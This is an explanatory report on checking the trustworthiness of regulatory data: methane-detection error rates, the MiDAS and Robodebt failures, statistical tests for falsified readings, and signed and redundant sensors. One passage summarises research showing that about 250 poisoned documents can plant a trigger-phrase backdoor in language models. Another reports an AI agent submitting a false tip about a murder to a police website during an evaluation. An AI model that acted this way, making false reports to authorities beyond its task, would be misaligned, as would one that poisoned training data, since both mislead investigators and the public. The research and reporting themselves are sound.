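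In mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Lawmakers were still considering the Act at the end of the month, so Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that Nvidia can change.

### Chips rented from abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. The chips stay where the seller said they would be, so they would pass any location check.

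Under a threshold BIS introduced in November 2026, an overseas data centre needs a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. An H100 scores just under 16,000 on the measure used in US export rules, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centres that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

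This trigger rule is based on how much computing power a data centre rents to Chinese companies. Nvidia reportedly now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating chips. Those lists could help show who is near the limit, but the neoclouds write them themselves, and a listed customer may be renting for someone else.

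## What changes when an AI system reads the data and acts on it?

Satellites and sensors produce more data than regulators' staff can read, so some agencies now have AI models read it first. A person can then check what the AI flags, or a computer can issue the notice, fine or debt claim without that check.

MARS, the UN's methane alert system, leaves it to people to act on the data. China's environment ministry has replaced many of its site visits with remote checks. According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin Global published with its report, digital methods produced 342 leads and 75 formal cases in the ministry's work on illegal waste sites. If those figures are right, 22% of the leads became cases. The other leads weren't necessarily wrong, since some may have been minor or may still be open.

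Cutting visits also makes it harder to know what the remote system misses. The ministry would need to keep visiting a random sample of unflagged sites to estimate that.

### How often the methane model is wrong

The UN's researchers, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, tested their model on 43,529 images from 2024, in which analysts had found 1,813 plumes. The model found 79% of the real plumes (its recall) and wrongly flagged about 8% of the images without a plume (its false positive rate).

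The model wrongly flagged 8% of the images without a plume, and those images outnumbered images with a plume by 23 to 1. It found about 1,430 plumes and raised about 3,220 false flags, so only 31% of its flags were right.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The model classified 92% of the images correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 96%.

The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and normally flags those above 0.5. A higher cut-off removes false flags but also misses real plumes. The table shows what the published rates imply for the same 2024 images.

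| Cut-off | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (normal) | 1,430 | 380 | 3,220 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 1,250 | 560 | 1,160 | 52% |
| 0.98 | 1,060 | 750 | 480 | 69% |

If an agency had automatically fined the operator for every flag, the normal cut-off would have produced about 2.5 unfounded fines per site in a single year, across 1,289 sites. The strictest cut-off would still have produced about 480 unfounded fines and would have missed 42% of the plumes.

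The version in daily use probably does better, because the UN retrains it often and can now train it on the images held back for this test. But the recall figure counts only plumes that analysts could see, so a leak too small to show up in the image doesn't count as a miss.

### Why rare events produce so many false flags

The share of flags that are right depends on how common plumes are as well as on the model. If P is the share of images that contain a plume, then:

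share of flags that are right = (recall × P) ÷ (recall × P + false positive rate × (1 − P))

The test included 592 sites from the model's training data and 697 new ones. Recall and the false positive rate were almost the same for both groups. But 5.7% of the images from the training sites contained a plume, compared with 1.5% from the new sites. As a result, 41% of flags were correct at the training sites and only 13% at the new ones. An agency that extends its monitoring from known offenders to everyone should expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong, even if the model works just as well.

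Syria, by contrast, had the highest false positive rate of the 12 regions tested, at 15%, but about half of the flags there were correct because plumes were so common.

Successful enforcement would cause the same problem. Suppose operators fixed their leaks until only 0.5% of images showed a plume. With the error rates from the test, 5% of flags would be correct at the normal cut-off and 20% at the strictest. If penalties were automatic, a growing share would fall on honest operators as leaks declined, unless the model improved at the same pace.

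Waiting for a second flag at the same site would help, but less than if the errors were independent, in which case an 8% chance of one false flag would mean a 0.6% chance of two in a row. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues report that smoke, thin cloud, cloud shadow and changes in the ground surface can all look like methane. Smoke may clear before the next image, but a changed patch of ground may still be there and cause a second false flag.

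### What the analysts do

Before a notice goes out, analysts compare the flagged image with a separate physics-based calculation of the methane. They also check whether the suspected plume matches the wind direction and starts at a known facility. An additional analyst must confirm each plume that will lead to a notice. The 31% therefore measures the analysts' workload and is a poor guide to how many notices are wrong.

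The model still saves analysts a lot of work. Labelling one image by hand can take up to five minutes, and the system processes about 50,000 images a month. If analysts start with the images the model scores highest, they can find 500 plumes by checking 22 times fewer images. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say this lets a team of five do work that would otherwise take dozens of people.

A low cut-off makes sense when people check the results. They can discard a false flag in minutes, but they will probably never look at an image that the model didn't flag. If the agency sent notices without checking, the same cut-off would make most of them mistaken. An agency therefore can't take a model that works well as an assistant and simply connect it to the penalty system.

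### Can someone poison the training data?

So far the errors have been unintentional. The best recent evidence on how much corrupted data it takes to poison a model comes from language models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested. The 72 models were trained from scratch and had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Poisoning with 100 documents didn't work. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text.

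The models in this experiment wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. An ordinary test of the finished model would probably not include the phrase, so it would miss the problem. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use to adjust a trained model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

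The study covered only a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Further training on clean text weakened the effect in some experiments. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether poisoning early in training would survive the safety training that companies normally do before releasing a model.

The figure of 250 can't be applied directly to a model that reads sensor data. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The UN's images come from European and US government satellites, and a team of seven analysts labelled them by hand. The methane model's training set contained 3,433 images with plumes, so 250 of them would be about 7%, a much larger share than in the language models. A model that marks plumes in an image may also respond to bad examples differently from one that predicts text.

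The finding suggests that an agency shouldn't rely on a large amount of good data to cancel out a little bad data. The risk is greatest when the monitored party supplies the training data. Suppose a regulator uses data from plants' own instruments to train a model to recognise normal chimney readings. If some plants were already falsifying their data, the model would learn the false level as normal and might flag an honest plant for reporting higher readings. The regulator would need an independent source, such as the satellite data on Chinese power plants, to discover the mistake.

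The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its US, British and New Zealand counterparts recommend retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. They also warn that bad data can affect any later model built on the first. Two agencies using different products could therefore share an error without knowing it if both products started from the same model.

### Michigan's fraud findings

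Automated enforcement can also fail when nobody has tampered with anything. Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

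When the state rechecked some of the cases, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer had decided alone and cases it had passed to an investigator.

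| How the state reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports.

The investigators probably prevented some mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many, because the state did not assign cases at random and may have given them the ones with stronger evidence. A 44% reversal rate is also far too high. Adding a person achieves little if that person lacks the time or information to question the computer's output, or assumes it is right.

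According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in this explanation, because it suggests the computer was at least right about the overpayments. Even by this account, the system treated a discrepancy in the records as proof of dishonesty. An overpayment is a poor proxy for fraud, since people also make mistakes on forms.

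Other errors came from the timing of the data. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some people had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. An accurate wage report could therefore still lead to a false accusation.

The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A state audit the following spring concluded that the agency still needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them. People can hardly correct a wrong number if they don't know which one it is, and only 4,955 cases from the period had ended in an appeal.

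### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar timing error on a much larger scale. In 2015 it introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their income. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, although entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight.

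Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing. The scheme would count A$13,000 as undeclared income earned while on benefits and produce a false debt, even though the tax record and the person's own report were both correct.

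The failure was in the processing, so tamper-proof tax records would not have prevented it. It also did not require sophisticated AI, because averaging is a single division. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in the preface reproduced by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission also found that the scheme did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

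The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. RNZ (2025) reports that the commission found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

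The error was not hard to find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. A human official who made this mistake could have affected only their own cases, whereas the formula repeated it in hundreds of thousands of cases while ministers defended it.

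A settlement in September 2025 brought the total cost of repayment and compensation to about A$2.4 billion. Most of that is forgiven debt rather than new money for the victims. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* breaks the total down into A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts, A$112 million in earlier compensation and A$475 million from the latest settlement.

### A false tip from an AI agent

AI systems can also supply false data to an agency. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

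The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so it did not affect an investigation.

No one had set out to deceive the police, so this was not quite sensor spoofing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour the company found. According to the paper, the cases had minimal real-world impact, and some involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies.

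The tip that ended up in a spam folder shows a weakness in rules that rely on reports from the public, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens. An agency might send an inspector after ten complaints about a factory, assuming that ten people took the trouble to complain. AI agents can fill in forms with almost no human effort, so the number of complaints is becoming weaker evidence that anything is wrong. The same applies to disease surveillance systems that search for unofficial reports of an outbreak.

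The spam filter worked in this case, but a stricter filter will also discard more genuine tips. If an agency then uses AI to sort the remaining tips, both a tip and the decision to ignore it may come from a machine. A person would have to read some of the rejected tips to estimate how many were genuine.

### Is automation worth the risk?

The case for automation is strongest where people could never look at all the data. When Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran the UN's model on more than 300 oil and gas facilities in Libya, it found methane sources that nobody had known about. At one facility, the operator traced the methane to tanks of used drilling fluid and eliminated a leak that might have continued for years without the model.

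Automation also reduces the influence of local officials. In Xi'an and Linfen, officials who stood to benefit from low readings were close enough to interfere with the monitoring stations. No local official handles a satellite image on its way to the UN's model, so there is nobody at that stage to bribe or threaten.

Someone still chooses the cut-off and the list of sites. In the 2024 test, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.98 would have reduced flags from about 4,650 to 1,540, and nobody living near a leak could have noticed the change. Automation removes many small opportunities for corruption, but it gives anyone who wants to influence the result more reason to target these two choices. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing both settings and recording who changes them.

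Shared errors are a more serious objection. Human inspectors make different mistakes from one another, so a second inspector may notice what the first missed, but a single model repeats its mistakes everywhere it runs. It may also make more mistakes in some places than in others. In the 2024 test, the methane model missed about 15% of the plumes in the United States and 31% of those in Libya. If penalties followed automatically, Libyan operators would escape them about twice as often for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

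People can also use information that the system doesn't have. An analyst can ask an operator whether a plume came from planned maintenance, and an investigator can ask a benefit claimant when they were paid. This takes time, and Michigan's results show that human review can still miss many errors. Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that the system didn't use and can reject a flag without having to justify the decision to a manager who wants more cases.

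On this evidence, an agency can reasonably use AI to decide where its staff look first. It could also automate steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as ordering another image. Automating fines and debts is harder to justify, because even at the methane model's strictest setting, almost one in three would penalise the wrong party.

Removing the reviewers would also affect future versions of the model. The reviewers' corrections become training data, and the UN plans to retrain the model every three to four months. If the UN used unchecked flags at the normal cut-off, more than two-thirds of the new "plume" examples would contain no plume, and the plumes the model had missed would be labelled as clean air. Each new version would then be trained on the previous version's mistakes, even if nobody had tried to poison the data.

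## How can falsified data be detected from the data themselves?

A regulator often has only the numbers that the monitored party sent in. Honest measurements tend to follow certain patterns, which people often break when they change or invent readings. Several statistical tests check for such breaks by comparing the data with what honest reporting should produce, so their results can mislead if that expectation is wrong.

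### Too many values just under the line

The weather doesn't depend on legal limits, so over many days, unaltered readings from an air monitor should fall just above a limit about as often as just below it. If someone lowers the readings that narrowly exceed the limit, the number of readings drops suddenly just above it.

The standard test for this comes from the economist Justin McCrary. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, sorted values into narrow bins, none of which straddled the limit. He then fitted a smooth curve to the bin heights on each side and compared the two curves where they met the limit:

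θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Unfalsified data should give a θ close to zero. If the curves reach 30 readings per bin just above the limit and 60 just below, θ is ln(30/60), or −0.69, and the test calculates whether chance could explain a difference that large. The result depends partly on the bin width and the amount of smoothing the analyst chooses. A later version by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma requires only one such choice.

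McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the result precisely, the distribution of the Democratic vote share showed no jump at 50%. In votes on bills inside the House, where members can make deals and see how their colleagues voted, the test found strong evidence of a jump. Nobody had falsified those tallies, so a jump shows only that someone could control the number precisely, which may be legal.

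A jump at the threshold is more suspicious in air pollution data than in training compute data, because a developer can stop a training run at almost any total. A city can close factories on a bad day, but it can't control the concentration precisely enough to keep it just below the limit.

China's "blue-sky days" are the best-known application. A day qualified if the city's air pollution index was no higher than 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned full marks for air quality in a national assessment if 85% of its days qualified. Time magazine reported in *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* that Chengdu had 52 days just under the cut-off in 2007 and none just over it.

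Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, applied McCrary's test to 113 Chinese cities over 2001–2010. About half had a jump in the distribution of readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the pollutant that usually kept a day from qualifying. They found no jumps for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which a city had much less reason to misreport, so a general quirk of the instruments or the weather is unlikely to explain the PM10 jumps.

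Ghanem and Zhang used confidential data on concentrations rather than the published index because the formula that converts concentrations into index values can create a break even if no reading is falsified. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, an earlier study of 37 Chinese cities, found a jump in the index itself.

A jump doesn't directly show how many days someone altered. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year. In a year with 250 blue-sky days, that would be 10 to 42 days.

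### Unlikely digits

Benford's law predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in a set of numbers:

share of numbers starting with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many genuine datasets whose values span several orders of magnitude, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it starts with 1 for much longer than it starts with 9. People who invent numbers often use the first digits more evenly.

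Benford's law works best for data that span a wide range, such as tens to tens of thousands, and fails for data in a narrow range. If a monitor's honest readings all lie between 20 and 60, none of them starts with 1. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* reports that researchers have used the law to argue that richer and more democratic countries were less likely to manipulate their COVID-19 totals. But epidemic totals can also stay in a narrow range. A country that stops an outbreak early may report nearly the same total for months, so its first digits won't fit the law even if the totals are honest.

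Falsified data are easier to detect when they can be compared with trustworthy data from the same place. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* compares Beijing's official readings with those from a monitor at the US Embassy. The official data fitted Benford's law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the embassy data did not change. A change in the city's air therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the city changed how it measured its air at the same time, which could have altered the digits even if the earlier data were not falsified.

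Another study casts doubt on the date in that title. *An Investigation of the Quality of Air Data in Beijing* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2014) examined second digits, whose frequencies Benford's law also predicts, in data from 35 Beijing monitors in 2013 and 2014. Data from a substantial number of the monitors did not match the prediction, although the embassy's data did. The study tested an index instead of raw concentrations, so the index formula may have affected the digits. Digit tests are the weakest of the methods here because an odd result has many possible causes.

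### Too little variation

If many people each have a small, independent chance of dying of a disease on a given day, the daily number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count that averages 100 deaths a day should therefore have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

Such a count would fall between 98 and 102 on about one day in five. The chance of this happening seven days in a row is about 1 in 86,000, and fourteen days in a row about 1 in 7 billion. Weeks of values between 98 and 102 are therefore not credible as raw counts, although they could be averages labelled as daily figures.

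Deaths in an epidemic aren't fully independent, because one crowded event can infect many people. Offices also report fewer deaths at weekends, and epidemics grow and shrink. These effects add variation, so honestly reported counts should normally vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. Counts that vary less than it predicts are called underdispersed.

*Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) tests whether official COVID-19 figures vary less than random counts should. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported daily deaths of 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793. The mean was 794.7, so the variance should have been at least about 795, but it was 10.6. Kobak ran a million simulations of Poisson counts with the same mean, and only seven had a variance that low. In the United States, the mean that week was 1,657 and the variance was above 130,000.

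He then tested 100 weeks of data from 237 countries and territories. Seventeen had suspiciously steady death counts: Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Albania in Europe; Turkey, Syria, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Algeria in the Middle East and North Africa; Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan, Mongolia and Cambodia elsewhere in Asia; and Venezuela and El Salvador in Latin America. Qatar, Tajikistan and the United Arab Emirates had suspiciously steady case counts.

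A separate test of weekly totals flagged Belarus again and also Nicaragua, which had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021. If the true average is one death a week, the chance of exactly one in each of ten weeks is about 1 in 22,000.

Kobak also tested smaller areas. The test flagged 82 of Russia's 85 regions and none of the 60 US public health jurisdictions.

#### Innocent explanations

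Kobak considered deliberate tampering the most likely explanation for the steady figures, but noted that it need not be malicious. An official might spread a backlog of deaths evenly over several days, for example, which would make the daily figures false but leave the total correct. Kobak thought limited testing capacity an unlikely explanation, although a country that can process only a fixed number of tests might report that maximum every day. Most of the steady figures were for deaths, which were far fewer than cases, and many countries had reported higher numbers in earlier weeks, so they had not reached a limit.

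Excess mortality provides a separate check. Of the ten countries with the highest ratios of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths, the underdispersion tests flagged the top eight. Mongolia's counts were also steady, but its ratio was below 1, so they don't appear to have hidden any deaths. A country can also pass the test and still undercount deaths. Kobak pointed out that many developing countries miss most COVID-19 deaths while honestly reporting the ones they know about.

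### Gaps on bad days

If equipment fails at random, a monitor should be about as likely to lose data on a clean day as on a polluted one. Mu, Rubin and Zou used this idea to find US air monitors that lost data around pollution alerts.

Some monitors had only a few alerts, so a standard formula for statistical significance could have been badly wrong. Mu and colleagues instead compared the real alerts with imaginary alerts on random placebo dates, as they did for the Jersey City monitor. This method accounts for a monitor's usual pattern of outages. If a monitor often breaks down for a week at a time, the placebo results will include those breakdowns too.

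Placebo dates don't rule out every innocent cause. Some carbon monoxide monitors shut down for part of the year, and a shutdown that began near an alert could look like a response to it. Mu and colleagues showed that a stricter version of the test avoids this mistake by flagging a monitor only if it collected less data around the alert than both before and after it.

### The problem of testing 1,359 monitors

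A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 5% of honest monitors, so it would have flagged about 68 of the study's 1,359 monitors even if all of them had been honest. It flagged about 159 (11.7%), so roughly four in ten flags could have been due to chance. An agency that penalised every flagged operator would punish dozens of innocent ones.

The excess is probably real, because it came from monitors that lost data around alerts, and chance alone should produce just as many monitors with unusually complete data at those times.

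To shorten the list, Mu and colleagues used a method called false discovery control, which limits the expected share of false flags on it. It starts with each monitor's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if alerts have no effect on the monitor. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ 1,359

The list includes every monitor up to that rank. It contained about 71 monitors, or 5.2% of the total, of which three or four should be false positives on average. The cut-off at rank 71 is about 0.0026, nearly 20 times stricter than 0.05.

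The stricter list also leaves out some monitors that probably did lose data around alerts. It has about 67 flags that are likely to be genuine, while the first list had about 90 more flags than chance would produce. The stricter list is better for deciding whom to question first, and the first list is better for estimating how common the pattern is.

The Jersey City monitor had a p-value of 0.014, so it would miss the stricter cut-off. But people already suspected that monitor because of its gap during the bridge closure, so its result deserves more weight than the same p-value from a monitor that stood out only in a search of all 1,359.

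Any fixed cut-off also leaves near misses unflagged. Among the unflagged fine-particle monitors within 20 miles of a flagged one, more than 18% had p-values between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with 3% of those 50 to 100 miles away. An inspector who visits a flagged monitor should therefore check nearby monitors too.

Kobak dealt with the same problem by flagging a country's daily figures only if at least 15 of the 100 weeks, or four in a row, were significant at the 5% level. He put the chance of flagging a country with honest data at 0.0007, so a search of 237 countries should produce almost no false flags.

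### Disagreement with an independent channel

Two untampered instruments in the same place won't agree exactly, but the difference between them should be fairly stable. A difference that grows when the monitored party has most to lose is more suspicious than a constant one. *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a study that compared local stations with US-run monitors between 2015 and 2017 and found systematic underreporting in four of the five cities tested, particularly on highly polluted days. The researchers said their results did not disprove other findings that China's air had improved.

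Even this pattern can have an innocent cause. A flaw in the Teledyne T640 made its readings differ more from those of reference samplers when the air was smoky.

The two channels must also measure the same thing. Around 2010, Beijing officials rated the air "good" or "excellent" almost 80% of the time, while embassy data indicated that it was "hazardous" more often than good, according to Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies*. But the embassy measured PM2.5, which the official ratings left out because China did not yet regulate it, so even honest officials could have published much better ratings than the embassy's. Satellite comparisons have similar problems when pixels are large or include other sources.

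### What machine learning adds

Each test described so far checks for one pattern chosen in advance. A machine-learning model can search many variables at once for unusual combinations. But to measure how well it detects falsification, researchers need to know which records are false, and they usually know only about the falsifiers who were caught.

Researchers can test a detection algorithm by simulating the tampering. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) tests one on emissions data from vehicles in the Chinese city of Hefei, using a mathematical model of how someone might falsify the reports. This shows whether the algorithm can find the kind of tampering its designers imagined, but real tampering may look different.

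Another way is to train a model on past penalties. *Efficient Detection of Environmental Violators* (2020) combines data from Chinese factories' exhaust monitors with public records of violations. A factory that falsified its data without being caught would count as honest in those records, so a model trained on them may learn to miss similar factories.

An anomaly detector that does well in general data checking can still raise mostly false alarms when falsified records are rare. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025) describes a detector whose recall rose from 0.53 to about 0.9 after improvements, with a false positive rate just under 10%. Suppose it performed equally well on 10,000 monitoring records, of which 100 were falsified. It would find about 90 of the falsified records but also flag nearly 1,000 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its flags would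 be correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect with real data. It used a simple detector, not a trained model, to search share-index futures prices for sudden moves caused by economic announcements, and used official calendars to determine which detections were real.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
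|---|---|---|
| Scheduled central bank meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Someone who tested the detector only on the first two sets of dates would expect about 95% of its detections to be right, but on the third set 18% were. A falsification detector that performs well on convicted companies could also be right less often than expected when it flags a company, because testing it only on guilty companies doesn't measure how often it flags honest ones.

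Language models could help with other checks, such as comparing a factory's records with an inspector's notes. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,521 tasks drawn from real Chinese environmental enforcement cases. The models did well where the facts and rules were clear but were unreliable at detecting contradictions and combining evidence from several sources. An investigator needs both skills to notice that a furnace log contradicts an emissions record.

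### From a flag to an inspection

These tests find anomalies but cannot show intent. They can also miss falsification that is small or consistent. For example, the T640's unintentional error of about 20% would have left little sign in its own data.

A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect but a poor basis for a penalty. An inspector can examine the instrument, ask for maintenance records and find out who was on duty, and the operator can explain circumstances that the statistical test couldn't take into account. In Xi'an, the low readings only prompted the inspection, and the convictions rested on the blocking of the air inlet, which investigators could prove.

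## Which technical protections keep measurements trustworthy?

Statistical tests can find suspicious data only after someone has submitted it. Technical protections are meant to stop people from falsifying readings, or at least to make interference leave a trace. The best evidence on whether such a protection works comes from China, where the central government automated air monitoring stations because it suspected local tampering.

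### What automation revealed in China

After automation, stations sent their readings directly to the central government, so local officials no longer handled them. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this change to estimate how accurate the earlier reports had been. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), they took the automation dates for 123 cities from news reports and compared the PM10 levels that 654 stations reported before and after automation.

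This is a regression discontinuity design. It tests for a jump in the readings themselves on a particular date, whereas McCrary's test checks for a jump in the number of readings at a legal limit. Changing how a station reports doesn't change the air, so if reported pollution jumps on that date, the reporting has probably changed. A drop in wind that week could also raise pollution in one city, but the same coincidence is unlikely in many cities with different dates.

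Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, a city with a true level of 135 micrograms per cubic metre had been reporting about 100, so the earlier figures left out about a quarter of the pollution. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had protected themselves too little because of the old figures.

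The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, but statistically significant in only 33 of them. The study is therefore better evidence that underreporting was common than that any particular city underreported. New equipment could also account for part of the rise, since instruments of different designs can give different readings, as the Teledyne T640 and its reference samplers did. A difference in equipment should have raised readings almost everywhere, so the uneven results are evidence against this explanation. However, estimates for single cities are too noisy to rule it out.

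Automation protected data during transmission and storage but left the sensors open to tampering. After automation, officials blocked the inlet in Xi'an and interfered with the stations in Linfen. The 35% jump therefore measures how much the reports changed, but the new reports may still have been inaccurate. Where officials also lowered the automated readings, the earlier reports were further from the truth than the jump suggests.

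Some cities also cleaned the air around their monitors. China judges a city's progress by the average reading across its monitoring stations. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite estimates of fine particles from 2008 to 2017. It found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to unmonitored areas farther away, because local governments targeted the areas around the monitors. If they cut emissions there, this was avoidance, and no protection on the instrument could have stopped it.

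The central government later transferred the operation and maintenance of stations from local authorities to private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* notes that this reduced the scope for direct manipulation but may have created new problems. For example, a firm that works in a city every day might want to stay on good terms with local officials.

### What a signed reading proves

Digital signatures protect the same stages as automation, and they also let outsiders check whether a reading has been altered. An instrument can sign each reading with a secret key, as a chip signs its reply in a location check, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone changes 118 to 98 in the database, the signature no longer matches. Signing is a form of tamper evidence, since it reveals the change but doesn't prevent it.

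The instrument can also sign the time and a serial number with each reading. Nobody can then pass off last week's reading as today's, and a jump from reading 4,001 to reading 4,003 shows that one is missing, though not why. A signed record from the US monitors that lost data around pollution alerts would have had the same gaps.

Attestation, which identifies the chip in a location check, can also show which software a device is running, so a regulator can compare it with the approved version. Proposals for tamper-evident AI servers rely on the same principle. But attestation would only have confirmed that Volkswagen's diesel cars were running the software the company had installed. To detect the cheating, the regulator would also have had to examine that software and find the part that recognised the test.

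If the key has stayed secret, a valid signature proves which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the air at the inlet was representative. If the instrument in Xi'an had signed its data, the low readings taken while officials blocked its inlet would still have had valid signatures. A badly calibrated instrument also produces validly signed errors. Regulators may trust such readings more than they should because the cryptography is sound.

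Signatures also help a little at the processing stage. If the regulator keeps the signed hourly readings and publishes its formula, an outsider can recalculate the annual mean and check whether someone left out days or applied an unexplained correction. Signatures don't protect the decision stage, because an agency can ignore a signed reading as easily as an unsigned one.

### Using several sensors

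A regulator needs something to compare a reading with to catch falsification at the sensor stage. Suppose the limit is 100 and five sensors measure the same air. Three accurate sensors read 118, 120 and 122, and two false ones each read 60. The mean is 96, so a rule based on the mean misses the breach. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 118, which is above the limit.

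A false reading can shift the mean by any amount. If the two false sensors read 0, the mean falls to 72, but the median stays at 118 because the order of the readings hasn't changed. But if three of the five sensors are false, the median is itself a false reading.

The median is also less reliable near the limit. If the honest sensors read 98, 101 and 104, two false readings of 60 bring the median down to 98, and the rule misses a narrow breach. This weakness is serious because companies just over the limit have the strongest reason to cheat.

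A shared cause can make any number of sensors wrong at once. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of giving a false reading. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are wrong at once is about 0.9%. If one person maintains all five, or all five contain the same faulty part, the chance could be 10%. Five T640 monitors would have agreed closely and shared the same error. Five sensors inside the same cloud of sprayed water would agree too. Redundancy therefore works best when the sensors differ in design, location and operator.

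### How many false sensors are too many?

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, worked out formal limits for control systems such as those in chemical plants. He treated each reading as a range that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method reports the range from the lowest to the highest value that meets this condition.

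Suppose each sensor in the example is accurate to within 3 units. The honest ranges are 115–121, 117–123 and 119–125, and both false ones are 57–63. With f = 2, the true value must lie in at least three ranges, and only values from 119 to 121 do. This result is narrower than any single sensor's range, and all of it is above the limit. It also identifies the two false sensors, because their ranges don't overlap it. A false sensor whose range did overlap the result would not be detected.

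How many sensors the method needs depends on how badly they can fail:

| How a false sensor can behave | Sensors needed to tolerate f false ones | To tolerate two |
|---|---|---|
| It fails in a way that is always detectable | f + 1 | 3 |
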